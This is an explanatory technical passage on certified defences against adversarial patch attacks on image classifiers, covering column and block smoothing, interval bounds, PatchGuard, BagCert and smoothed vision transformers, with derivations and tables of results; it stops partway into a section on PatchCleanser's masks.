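In their 2020 defence against patches, Levine and Feizi show the base model one connected region of the image in each copy and hide the rest. The region is a vertical strip in column smoothing and a square in block smoothing. The base model classifies every possible region, so both are forms of derandomised smoothing.

On a CIFAR-10 image, a strip 4 pixels wide contains 128 pixels, and a quarter of all such strips overlap a 5 by 5 patch. With scattered pixels, the defender could show only 11 per copy and still keep the patch out of at least three quarters of the copies.

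### From strips to votes

A strip is s pixels wide and as tall as the image. It can start at any pixel column, and a strip that runs past the right-hand edge continues at the left-hand edge. An image w pixels wide therefore gives w copies, one for each starting column.

Levine and Feizi fill the hidden area with the same null value as in randomised ablation. They train the base model on images with all but one strip hidden, and each strip width needs its own model. They use a small convolutional network for MNIST and the standard networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

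The base model gives every class a score between 0 and 1, and the scores for one copy add up to 1. Levine and Feizi set a threshold θ, and each copy votes for every class whose score reaches it, rather than only for the top-scoring class as in an ordinary vote. If θ = 0.3, a strip with scores of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.35 for "dog" votes for both, while a strip whose highest score is 0.2 abstains.

Letting the model abstain keeps strips without useful content from adding arbitrary votes. Letting it vote for several classes is meant to help when there are many classes and the correct one often scores high but not highest. Ties go to the class that comes earlier in the list.

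### Counting the strips that a patch can touch

Let n(c) be the number of strips that vote for class c. The theorem for columns says that no m by m patch can change the output from c if, for every rival class c′,

n(c) ≥ n(c′) + 2(m + s − 1),

with one extra vote needed if c′ comes before c in the list of classes.

To prove this, suppose that the patch covers pixel columns i to i + m − 1. A strip that starts at column x covers columns x to x + s − 1. The strip touches the patch only if it starts no later than the patch's last column and ends no earlier than the patch's first column, so

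i − s + 1 ≤ x ≤ i + m − 1.

This range contains m + s − 1 starting positions. The count stays the same at the edges of the image because the strips wrap around.

As in the toy vote with ten copies, each touched strip can at worst take one vote from c and give one to c′, so the lead of c shrinks by at most 2(m + s − 1). If the lead was larger than that, c still wins. If it was exactly that large, the worst case is a tie, which c wins if it comes first in the list.

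The argument still holds with the threshold, because one strip can add or remove at most one vote for any class. Some NeurIPS reviewers thought Levine and Feizi's work offered too little that was new, and one described both of its theorems as simple counting arguments.

For a 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10 and strips 4 pixels wide, m + s − 1 = 8, so the patch can touch 8 of the 32 strips. The leading class must be ahead by at least 16 votes. If "cat" gets 24 votes and "dog" gets 8, an attack can at worst produce a tie at 16 each. Ties go to the class that comes first in the CIFAR-10 list, which is "cat", so the image gets a certificate. If "dog" leads 24 to 8, the same tie would go to "cat", so "dog" needs 25 to 7 for a certificate. A count of 22 to 10 is never enough, because the attack could turn it into 14 to 18.

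A square block can overlap an m by m patch from m + s − 1 starting positions in each direction. The patch therefore touches (m + s − 1)² blocks, and the leading class must be ahead by twice that many votes. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 blocks of each size. With blocks 12 pixels wide, a 5 by 5 patch touches 256 of them, so the required lead is 512 votes.

### Choosing the width

Levine and Feizi tried every strip width from 1 to 11 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images (images set aside for choosing such settings). The table shows four of these widths for a 5 by 5 patch, with θ = 0.3. The numbers of strips and votes follow from the theorem.

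| Strip width s | Strips touched, of 32 | Lead needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 7 | 11 | 22 | 89.5% | 54.4% |
| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

Clean accuracy rises steadily with the width, because wider strips show more of the object. Certified accuracy rises at first and then falls. With strips one pixel wide, a lead of 10 votes is enough to certify an answer, but the classifier gets more than a quarter of the images wrong, and wrong answers never count towards certified accuracy. The classifier is right far more often with strips 11 pixels wide, but it needs a lead of 30 votes out of 32. At a width of 12, it would need all 32 votes and a tie-break in its favour.

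Dividing certified accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that have a certificate, which helps to separate the two effects. This share is about 70% at a width of 1 and 69% at a width of 4, so widening the strips to 4 makes more images recognisable with little loss of certification. The share then falls to 61% at a width of 7 and 49% at a width of 11, because each extra pixel of width raises the required lead by two votes and the votes don't become unanimous fast enough to compensate.

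Block smoothing shows the same pattern. Its best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.1%, using blocks 12 pixels wide, with 86.4% clean accuracy. A patch touches a quarter of these blocks, the same share as for strips at their best width. Strips did slightly better despite showing fewer pixels, 128 instead of 144. The gap was larger on MNIST, where vertical strips certified 53.2% and blocks 44.0%. One likely reason is that a vertical strip spans the full height of the image and so includes parts of the object that lie far apart. Direction also matters, since horizontal strips certified only 45.3% on MNIST.

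Levine and Feizi also tried showing several separate pieces together. On MNIST, two blocks of 4 by 4 pixels certified 43.4%, almost as much as the best single block. Two strips one pixel wide certified 39.2%, well below the best single strip. A patch touches a third of these pairs but only 21% of single strips two pixels wide, which show the same number of pixels.

The best strip width hardly depended on the size of the patch, so a defender can train one model for many patch sizes. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, object that certificates of this kind require the patch size, which a defender rarely knows in practice. But the defender can count the votes without knowing the size, then work out the largest patch that could not overturn the lead. With strips 4 pixels wide, no patch up to 7 pixels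 wide can overturn a lead of 21 votes.

The lead cannot exceed the number of strips, which limits the size of patch the method can certify. Yang and colleagues derive from this that column smoothing cannot certify any patch wider than half the image. At the best strip width for CIFAR-10, the limit is 13 of 32 pixels, and certifying a patch that wide would require a unanimous vote.

### What exact counting and abstention contribute

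Levine and Feizi also ran column smoothing with random sampling to measure the benefit of classifying every strip. This version used the same sample sizes and confidence level as randomised ablation. The table gives each version's certified accuracy on validation images at its best strip width.

| Dataset | Random strips | All strips, one vote each | All strips, θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16.3% | 22.2% | 53.2% |
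| CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 57.4% | 58.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the full method certified 58.1% of images, compared with 50.4% for random sampling. The threshold contributes less than one percentage point of this gain, and the rest remains if each strip votes only for its top class.

The arithmetic suggests that errors in the estimate explain little of the gain. At a width of 4, the sampled version requires the leading class to have more than 75% of the votes. A class with 25 of the 32 strips has 78.1%, and 10,000 draws are enough to place that share safely above 75%. The sampled version loses more by assuming that all remaining votes go to a single rival. If the leading class has 22 votes and three rivals have 4, 3 and 3, its lead is 18 and the exact count gives a certificate. The sampled version gives none, because the leading class has only 69% of the votes.

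On MNIST, by contrast, abstention accounted for most of the improvement. With strips two pixels wide, it raised clean accuracy from 72.8% to 96.8% and certified accuracy from 19.2% to 53.2%. Many strips of a handwritten digit contain only black background. A base model that must always output a class votes arbitrarily on these empty strips, and those votes can outnumber the votes from strips that contain part of the digit. Strips of natural photographs nearly always contain some information, which is probably why abstention had so little effect on CIFAR-10.

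With very small blocks, the empty copies determined the result. When each copy had to vote for one class, blocks one to three pixels wide gave clean and certified accuracies of 10.8% on MNIST, as would be expected from a classifier that returns the same digit for every image. No patch can change such a classifier's answer, and it is right only when the image shows that digit.

### Test results in 2020

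Levine and Feizi chose the settings on validation images and measured the final results on separate test images. The only earlier certified defence built for patches, by Chiang and colleagues, uses interval bounds. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Dataset and patch | Interval bounds | Column smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 by 5 | 92.0% / 60.4% | 96.5% / 52.4% |
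| CIFAR-10, 5 by 5 | 47.8% / 30.3% | 83.8% / 57.6% |
| ImageNet, 42 by 42 | no result | 44.6% / 13.9% |

Column smoothing nearly doubled the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and greatly improved clean accuracy, but it certified fewer images on MNIST. It was the first defence with certificates against patches on ImageNet, where the images were 299 pixels wide and the patch covered about 2% of the area. With strips 25 pixels wide, such a patch can touch 66 of the 299 strips, so the leading class needs a lead of 132 votes.

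On ImageNet, the defence's clean accuracy was more than 30 percentage points below the 76.1% that Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) report in *PatchGuard* for an undefended ResNet-50. One of the NeurIPS reviewers thought this drop made the method impractical. Levine and Feizi tried only one strip width on ImageNet. They tested 1,000 images, so the certified accuracy has a margin of error of about two points.

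They compare the 13.9% with the 14% accuracy that Chiang and colleagues measured for the best uncertified defence of the time under an attack designed to defeat it. That defence had a clean accuracy of 71%, but the 14% is only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, as later defences have certified many more ImageNet images.

### The earlier certificate from interval bounds

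Chiang and colleagues certify a single network on the complete image, without a vote. For a given patch position, they assign the interval from 0 to 1 to every pixel inside the patch, since the attacker may choose any value, and keep the known value of every pixel outside it. They then calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each unit of the network could take.

Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a is a pixel inside the patch and b is a pixel outside it with the value 0.2. The result lies between −0.6 and 1.4. If the network then replaces negative numbers with zero, as most networks do, the interval becomes 0 to 1.4. For a whole layer with weights W and bias b, the centre z and the half-width r of the intervals become

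z′ = Wz + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At the last layer, the method checks whether the lowest possible score of the correct class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class. If this holds for every patch position, the image gets a certificate.

The intervals are always wide enough to be safe, but they are often much too wide. For example, if two units both equal a, their difference is always 0, but the method treats their intervals as independent and gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. Such errors add up over the layers, so an ordinary network would get hardly any certificates.

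Chiang and colleagues therefore train the network to keep its intervals narrow, which greatly reduces its accuracy. Their largest CIFAR-10 network reaches about 89% with ordinary training but only 47.8% when trained for certificates against 5 by 5 patches.

The number of possible patch positions is a further problem. A 5 by 5 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 784 places, and each requires its own calculation. Training a small network on all of them took 45.8 hours of graphics processor time and gave 22.0% certified accuracy. Training on only ten random positions per step took 0.8 hours and gave 18.6%. This saving allowed Chiang and colleagues to train the larger network that reached 30.3%. A 42 by 42 patch on a 299 by 299 image would have more than 66,000 positions, and Chiang and colleagues considered the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

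### Run times and attacks

Column smoothing runs the base model once per strip and uses the same runs for both the prediction and the certificate. On one graphics processor, Levine and Feizi needed about 6 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image with strips and 170 milliseconds with blocks, since there are 32 times as many blocks. An ImageNet picture took about 2.5 seconds of processor time with strips. Training on CIFAR-10 took 2.5 hours, while the best network of Chiang and colleagues took 15.4 hours on the same type of processor.

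These times are short compared with those of sampled smoothing, but long for a system that has to process a stream of camera images. Xiang and colleagues measured 388 milliseconds per image for classification with strips on ImageNet-size pictures, compared with 12 milliseconds for an undefended ResNet-50.

Levine and Feizi also attacked column smoothing on 500 CIFAR-10 test images. A vote is either 0 or 1, so a small change to a pixel usually doesn't change the count, and an attacker can't use the count to improve a patch gradually. The attack therefore optimised the average of the base model's scores over all strips. It tried 80 random positions per image, with 150 steps each, and checked at every step whether the vote had changed to a wrong class.

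Accuracy under this attack never fell below certified accuracy, as the proof guarantees, and the defended model was far more robust than an undefended one. An attack that targets the votes more directly might make the model misclassify more of the uncertified images.

The researchers then tested an attack that changes every pixel slightly. It reaches all 32 strips at once, so the certificate gives no protection. Column smoothing was somewhat more vulnerable to this attack than the undefended network.

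### Wide patches and several stickers

The theorem for columns depends on the patch's width, m, but not on its height. The certificate therefore covers an attacker who changes every pixel in m neighbouring columns, but it gives little protection against a wide, short patch.

*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) reports the same dependence on shape that Hammoudeh and Lowd found. The certified accuracy of column smoothing on CIFAR-10 was close to zero for patches 24 pixels wide and 1 high, and for patches 12 wide and 2 high, because the formula requires such large leads for wide patches. With strips 4 pixels wide, a patch 24 pixels wide touches 27 of the 32 strips and requires a lead of 54 votes, which is impossible. A patch 12 pixels wide touches 15 strips and requires a lead of 30.

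Metzen and Yatsura conclude that column smoothing is not a general defence against patches, because an attacker has no reason to prefer squares. Block smoothing works better against flat patches. With blocks 12 pixels wide, the patch of 24 by 1 pixels touches 384 of the 1,024 blocks, so the top class must lead by 75% of the votes, which is difficult but possible. Interval bounds depend even less on the patch's shape. When Chiang and colleagues rearranged the 25 pixels of a square patch into a line, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 30.3% to 29.0%.

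Two separate stickers are a problem for both strips and blocks. If both measure 5 by 5 pixels and are far enough apart, they can touch 16 of the 32 strips, and only a unanimous vote could survive. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a paper on defending against several patches at once, raises a related objection about medical images, in which disturbances can be irregular and appear in several places, so a guarantee for one patch of known size may not apply.

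### Limiting the local scores inside a network

Other researchers obtained a similar guarantee from a single run of a specially built network. A convolutional network computes scores for many overlapping regions of the image and averages them. In ResNet-50, each score can depend on an area 483 pixels wide, which is larger than the image, so a small patch can influence most of the scores.

Xiang and colleagues tested patches covering 3% of an ImageNet picture. The patches raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4% but made 99.9% of the final predictions wrong. The patches often produced extremely high local scores for the wrong class, which then dominated the average.

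A BagNet is a convolutional network in which each local score depends only on a small window, for example 17 by 17 pixels. It resembles block smoothing, except that one run computes the scores for all windows. A patch affects only the scores of windows it touches, but one extreme score could still dominate the average. *Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) solves this by squeezing every local score into the range from −1 to 1. If a patch can affect k local scores, they can give a rival class a lead of at most 2k in total. The prediction is therefore safe if the leading class is ahead by more than 2k on the remaining scores.

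PatchGuard also relies on all the local scores a patch can affect being next to one another. For each class, it finds the group of neighbouring scores that supports the class most strongly, removes it, and adds up the rest. The group is as large as the area a patch can affect, which is 6 by 6 out of 26 by 26 local scores for a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image.

PatchGuard removes very strong support that an attacker creates for a wrong class in one place. Support that is too weak to stand out can't add more than PatchGuard removes elsewhere. The correct class also loses some support, so the certificate allows for that class losing both the scores under the patch and the strongest remaining group.

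Xiang and colleagues illustrate the value of position with eleven votes in a row, of which every third is wrong:

right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right.

A patch can change any three neighbouring votes. The correct class leads 8 to 3, but this lead of 5 is below the ordinary rule's threshold of 6, so column smoothing would give no certificate. But any three neighbouring votes include one that is already wrong, so the attacker can flip only two correct votes, and the correct class still wins 6 to 5 at worst.

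Metzen and Yatsura use this observation to get a tighter count. For every patch position, they check whether the correct class's lead among the untouched votes exceeds the number of touched votes, rather than comparing the total lead with twice the largest number of touched votes. In the example, the correct class leads by 6 to 2 among the untouched votes, and this lead of 4 exceeds the 3 votes that the attacker controls. On their own network, BagCert, the tighter count typically raised certified accuracy by about 3 percentage points without changing any prediction.

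The table compares the methods on patches that cover 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image or 2% of an ImageNet image. Xiang and colleagues measured the results in the first four rows, and Metzen and Yatsura measured those in the last. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 84.2% / 9.3% | 49.5% / 7.1% |
| Column smoothing | 83.9% / 56.2% | 44.4% / 14.0% |
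| PatchGuard with a BagNet | 83.9% / 47.3% | 54.6% / 26.0% |
| PatchGuard with strips | 84.6% / 57.7% | 43.6% / 15.7% |
| BagCert | 86% / 60% | certified: 22.9% |

Adding PatchGuard's masking to the strips improved certified accuracy by less than two points on either dataset. Combining the masking with a BagNet gave a larger gain on ImageNet and ran much faster, at about 17 milliseconds per image. On the small CIFAR-10 images, strips worked better than PatchGuard's BagNet. BagCert, which Metzen and Yatsura trained directly for certified accuracy, did well on both datasets. It certified at least 40% of CIFAR-10 images for every shape of 24-pixel patch they tested.

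These methods require a network with small windows, a restriction that Yang and colleagues blame for a significant loss of clean accuracy. Column smoothing works with any base model, so it can benefit from better networks without a new proof. *MRCert* (2026), a paper on patch certificates, describes column smoothing as the pioneer of later smoothing defences.

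## Strip smoothing with vision transformers

Salman and colleagues kept the theorem for column smoothing and replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer (ViT). Their largest ViT certified 38.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the picture, compared with 14.0% for Levine and Feizi's original version.

### Why transformers cope better with hidden images

Each layer of a convolutional network combines only neighbouring areas, so the network needs many layers to relate the top of a strip to the bottom. In all of these layers, the filters also process the hidden area on either side. Attention in a ViT relates every token to every other token, so the network can connect distant parts of the strip within one layer and give the hidden tokens little weight.

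For these reasons Salman and colleagues expected ViTs to do better, and their measurements agreed. On ImageNet, ViT-S (22 million parameters) classified single strips up to 12 percentage points more accurately than ResNet-50 (26 million). The measurements don't isolate the cause, though. According to *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2023), why ViTs outperform ResNets here still needs further analysis.

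Attention doesn't make an undefended ViT robust to patches. In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe how a small, high-contrast patch can draw attention away from the rest of the image and cause a confident error. Salman and colleagues found that simple patch attacks easily break both ordinary ViTs and convolutional networks. The smoothing certificates don't depend on how well the base model resists a patch.

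### From an image to a certificate

An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 strips, one for each starting column. The smoothed ViT does the following with each strip:

1. It sets every pixel outside the strip to zero. (Salman and colleagues found Levine and Feizi's special code for hidden pixels unnecessary.)
2. It turns the whole picture into tokens and adds to each token a code for its position.
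3. It drops every token whose square is completely hidden.
4. It passes the remaining tokens through the attention layers, which output one class.

The vote and the certificate then work as in column smoothing. The lead must exceed 2Δ votes, where Δ = m + b − 1 is the number of strips b pixels wide that a patch m pixels wide can touch. A patch covering 2% of the image is 32 pixels wide and can touch 50 strips of 19 pixels, so the leading class must be ahead by at least 101 votes, for example by 163 to 61.

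Dropping tokens hardly affects accuracy, because a fully hidden square contains no information and the position codes still indicate where the strip lies. It also greatly reduces computation. The full picture has 14 × 14 = 196 tokens of 16 by 16 pixels, but a strip 19 pixels wide usually overlaps only two columns, which leaves 28 tokens.

Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. The remaining layers process each token separately, and their computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. These layers account for most of the computation in a ViT of this size, so keeping a seventh of the tokens should reduce the computation for each copy to about a seventh. An undefended ViT-B, the largest transformer tested, takes 0.95 seconds to process 1,024 images on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, 224 complete copies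 of each image would take about 213 seconds. The smoothed version took 31.5 seconds, about a seventh of that time.

A convolutional network can't skip the hidden area in this way. Smoothed ViT-B was faster than a smoothed ResNet-18, which took 39.8 seconds, although ResNet-18 has about a seventh as many parameters.

### Results on ImageNet

Salman and colleagues started from networks already trained on complete ImageNet images and fine-tuned them all on strips 19 pixels wide. Wide ResNet-101-2, a convolutional network, has 126 million parameters, while ViT-B has 86 million. The certified accuracies are for patches 23, 32 and 39 pixels wide, which cover 1%, 2% and 3% of the image.

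| Base model | Strip width | Clean, undefended | Clean, smoothed | Certified, 1% | 2% | 3% | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 76.1% | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 37 | 76.1% | 57.8% | 23.1% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 149.5 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 19 | 78.9% | 61.4% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 24.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 79.9% | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 |
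| ViT-B | 19 | 81.8% | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 81.8% | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 58.7 |

ViT-S was more accurate than ResNet-50 even without a defence, but only by about 4 percentage points. After smoothing, the gap was 12 points in clean accuracy and 13 in certified accuracy. Size doesn't explain this, since ViT-S also beat a convolutional network almost six times as large. The advantage was much weaker among the smallest models. ViT-Tiny and ResNet-18 both lost between 19 and 20 points of clean accuracy to smoothing, and ViT-Tiny's certified accuracy was only 3 points higher.

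The comparison at a training width of 19 pixels is somewhat unfair to ResNets. When Salman and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on strips 37 pixels wide, it certified 27% of images against the 2% patch, up from 18%. That left the best ViT-S 6 points ahead. ResNets also overfitted badly to the strips, and the ResNet figures in the table already rely on early stopping.

Another group's results cast more doubt on a general accuracy advantage for transformers. In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) smoothed a ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network about the same size as ViT-B. With 37-pixel strips, its certified accuracy against the 2% patch was 36.7%, compared with 31.9% for their plain ViT-B. Salman and colleagues got 38.2% from a ViT-B of the same design, so the training procedure matters about as much as the type of network. The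 computation saved by dropping tokens doesn't depend on the training.

### Why width costs more on CIFAR-10

Salman and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels per side for the networks, but defined the strips and patches at the original size. The table gives their results with strips 4 pixels wide.

| Base model | Clean accuracy | Certified, 2 by 2 patch | Certified, 4 by 4 patch |
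|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.4% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 88.2% | 73.9% | 62.0% |
| ViT-S | 88.4% | 75.0% | 63.8% |
| ViT-B | 90.8% | 78.1% | 67.6% |

The ranking is the same as on ImageNet, with smaller gaps. An undefended ViT-B gets 97.1% on CIFAR-10, so smoothing lowers its accuracy by about 6 points, compared with about 12 on ImageNet.

The effect of strip width depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy peaked at a width of 4 and dropped steeply at larger widths, as Levine and Feizi had found. On ImageNet, nearly doubling the width from 19 to 37 raised ViT-B's clean accuracy by 4 points and lowered its certified accuracy by only 0.1 points.

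The difference is partly arithmetic, because each extra pixel of strip width raises the required lead by two votes, which is 6% of the total on CIFAR-10 but less than 1% on ImageNet. With a 4 by 4 patch on CIFAR-10 and a 2% patch on ImageNet, the standard widths both require a lead of about 45% of the votes. Doubling the strip width on CIFAR-10 would raise this to 69%, while going from 19 to 37 pixels on ImageNet raises it to 61%. The ImageNet test also covered a milder range of widths, since a 37-pixel strip is a smaller share of its image than a 6-pixel strip is on CIFAR-10.

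The rest depends on how quickly the votes become more unanimous as the strips show more. On ImageNet, agreement rose almost enough to meet the higher requirement. The share of ViT-B's correct answers that had a certificate fell only from 55% to 52%, while the number of correct answers rose. Salman and colleagues also retrained ViT-S on strips from 1 to 67 pixels wide. Training on strips wider than 19 pixels raised certified accuracy by at most 1.3 points. A defender can therefore save computation by training on narrow strips and still use wider ones in operation.

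Salman and colleagues warn that clean accuracy may still suffer on images where the evidence is confined to a small area, because many strips then contain none of it.

### Using every tenth strip

Neighbouring strips show almost the same pixels, so the defender can skip most of them. With a stride of s, the classifier uses only every s-th strip. A patch touches the strips that start within a run of m + b − 1 columns, and such a run contains at most

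Δ = ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉

of the remaining strips, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. (The paper's appendix prints s in place of b inside the brackets, but its results fit the version given here.)

With a stride of 10, 23 strips remain. For strips of 19 pixels, the run is 41 columns long for the 1% patch and 50 for the 2% patch. Dividing by the stride and rounding up gives 5 in both cases, so both patches require a lead of at least 11 of the 23 votes. The same images therefore pass both tests, and certified accuracy is identical. The table shows this for ViT-B, with values for 1%, 2% and 3% patches in order.

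| Strips used | Votes | Strips touched | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 224 | 41 / 50 / 57 | 69.3% | 43.8% / 38.3% / 34.3% | 31.5 |
| Every fifth | 45 | 9 / 10 / 12 | 69.0% | 40.6% / 37.7% / 32.0% | 6.3 |
| Every tenth | 23 | 5 / 5 / 6 | 68.3% | 36.9% / 36.9% / 31.4% | 3.2 |

Using a tenth of the strips makes the classifier ten times faster and lowers clean accuracy by one point. The rounding affects results for the 1% patch most, raising the required lead from 37% of the votes to 43% and lowering certified accuracy by 7 points. For the 2% patch, the required lead stays at roughly 44%, and certified accuracy drops by only 1.4 points.

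The formula can undercount the strips a patch touches at the edge of the image. Because 224 is not a multiple of 10, the last strip starts at column 220, only four columns from the right edge. If strips wrap around, as in the original method, a 32-pixel patch in the left corner can touch six of them (those starting at 0, 10, 20, 30, 210 and 220). A safe threshold for the 2% patch would then be the one used for the 3% patch in the table, which 31.4% of images met. A stride that divides 224, such as 8, avoids the problem.

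Skipping copies also makes block smoothing feasible on ImageNet, where the full set has 50,176 blocks per image. With blocks 75 pixels wide and a stride of 10 in both directions, a smoothed ViT-S was only 2.8 times slower than an undefended ResNet-50. Blocks remained less effective than strips, and their certified accuracy was up to 5 points lower with the best settings found for ViT-B.

### Training in stages: ECViT

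A network trained on complete pictures has to adapt abruptly when it suddenly sees only a strip. Chen and colleagues make the change gradual. Their model, ECViT, learns to classify partly hidden images and at the same time to reconstruct some of what is missing:

- In stage one it sees 60% of the image and reconstructs all of it.
- In stage two it sees 30% and reconstructs the surrounding 60%.
- In stage three it sees only a strip of the final width and reconstructs the surrounding 30%.

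Reconstructing the whole picture from one strip would be too hard, because the strip doesn't determine most of the content. The network instead predicts a compact description of each image square rather than its exact pixels. A separate pretrained network supplies the target descriptions.

After these stages, Chen and colleagues fine-tune the model with attention restricted to one strip at a time. They cut the image into adjacent strips and process them all in a single run. Shifting the cuts by one column at a time covers all 224 starting positions in b runs. Like token dropping, this avoids computation on hidden areas.

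With strips of 37 pixels, the large version, ECViT-B, reached 78.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet, only about 3 points below an undefended ViT-B. Its certified accuracy was 47.4%, 41.7% and 37.3% for the three patch sizes. On CIFAR-10, it had 93.5% clean accuracy and 76.4% certified accuracy against 4 by 4 patches.

The gain from the training method depends on the baseline. ECViT-B beat Chen and colleagues' own plain ViT-B by almost 10 points of certified accuracy for the 2% patch, but beat the ViT-B of Salman and colleagues by only 3.5 points. The small version had higher clean accuracy than their ViT-S at the same width, but slightly lower certified accuracy (29.7% compared with 30.7%). The later training stages help a little. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of stages while keeping the total training time fixed, certified accuracy for ECViT-B rose from 38.8% with one stage to 40.7%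 with two and 41.7% with three.

Progress on this measure has since been slow. *MRCert* reports that ViP and VOT, two later smoothing defences that use ViTs, certify 41.4% and 41.2% of ImageNet images against the 2% patch.

### Larger patches and lists of answers

If the strips are 19 pixels wide, a 96-pixel patch touches 114 of the 224. That is more than half, so no vote can guarantee the top answer. A weaker guarantee may still be useful in a product search, for example, where the right item only needs to appear among the first few results.

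*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) certifies that the true class stays among the top k. In its example, 17 copies of an image give 9 votes to "panda", 4 to "cat" and 4 to "dog", and the patch can change 3 of the panda votes. Panda is certain to stay in the top two, because it keeps at least 6 votes, and raising both cat and dog to 6 would take 4 votes. Earlier methods guarantee only third place because they compare panda with one rival at a time, and cat and dog could each reach 7 if they received all 3 changed votes.

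This count gave certified accuracies of up to 57.3% for 96-pixel patches when applied to every patch position. PatchGuard's pairwise rule, with ViT-B as the base model, could not certify any ImageNet image against patches of that size unless k was 1,000, the total number of classes.

### Several patches at once

With several patches, the overlap is at most the sum of the individual overlaps, and it equals that sum when no strip touches more than one patch. Two 1% patches placed well apart can touch 82 strips that are 19 pixels wide. The leading class must then be ahead by at least 165 votes, for example 195 to 29. Three such patches can touch 123 strips, which is more than half, so no certificate is possible.

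Patches that lie one above the other share columns, so the extra patches don't increase the overlap. A proof can't assume this arrangement, because the attacker chooses where the patches go.

*MRCert* gives proven results for two patches. It measures the share of clean images that would still earn a certificate after any one-patch attack. That certificate rules out harm from a further patch, so the original answer survives both. For VOT on ImageNet, the share was 30.5% with patches 16 pixels wide and 12.1% with patches 32 pixels wide, compared with 50.9% and 41.2% for a single patch. VOT certified no images against two 48-pixel patches.

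*Filtered-ViT* tries to weaken patches with a filter before applying strip smoothing with a ViT. The filter replaces each pixel's colour with a kind of median, the colour with the smallest total distance to the colours around it. Nearby pixels, pixels of similar colour and pixels that the network attends to count for more. The filter does this in windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and combines the three results, giving most weight to the window whose pixels are most alike.

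This can disrupt the fine noise that many patches depend on, but it can't remove a patch. For the central 17 by 17 pixels of a 23-pixel-wide patch, even the largest window contains only patch pixels.

The experiments used one to four LaVAN patches in the corners of ImageNet pictures. The table shows what the paper calls robust accuracy.

| Patches | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed ViT | Smoothed ResNet-50 |
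|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 53.2% | 43.8% | 30.2% |
| Two of 1% | 51.9% | 42.5% | 29.7% |
| Three of 1% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 23.5% |
| Four of 1% | 46.3% | 31.2% | 18.3% |
| One of 4% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 20.1% |

The filter's advantage over a plain smoothed ViT was 9 points with one small patch, 15 points with four, and almost zero with a single large patch of the same total area as the four.

None of these figures is a certified accuracy for several patches, because the definition of robust accuracy requires a lead above 2Δ, where Δ is calculated for a single patch. Placing patches in the corners is also a mild test for vertical strips. Two patches share the left-hand columns, two share the right-hand ones, and strips that wrap around can touch both pairs. The four patches together touch 64 strips of 19 pixels, about as many as one 4% patch. Four patches spread across the width could touch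 164.

The filter also complicates the proof for a single patch. A 7-pixel window spreads the patch's influence by 3 pixels in each direction, and a slightly larger Δ could account for this. But if the attention weights are computed from the whole image, a patch can alter the filtering everywhere, so no strip is guaranteed to be unaffected. The paper reports no attack optimised to pass through the filter, so accuracy against an attacker who knows about the filter could be much lower than reported.

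The reported clean accuracies should also be read with caution. They fall from 85.1% to 79.8% as the number of patches rises, although clean accuracy should not depend on patches. The highest also exceeds the 81.8% clean accuracy of an undefended ViT-B.

*Filtered-ViT* also includes two medical images with natural disturbances. An ordinary ViT misclassified a pacemaker on a chest X-ray as a lung mass in 74% of trials, and the filtered model did so in 36%. On a brain scan, the ordinary ViT misclassified an imaging artefact as small bleeds 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the filtered model.

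## Covering the patch with masks, and the test on traffic signs

Strip smoothing hides more than 80% of the picture in every copy, and its accuracy suffers because the base model receives so little of the image. Masking defences instead hide only a small area that may contain the patch. PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the picture, compared with 38.3% for the best smoothed ViT of Salman and colleagues. PatchCleanser lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy.

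### A set of masks for every position

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser uses a set of square masks in which at least one mask completely covers the patch, wherever it lies. Suppose the patch is p pixels wide and a new mask starts every s pixels. Each mask then needs a width of

m = p + s − 1.

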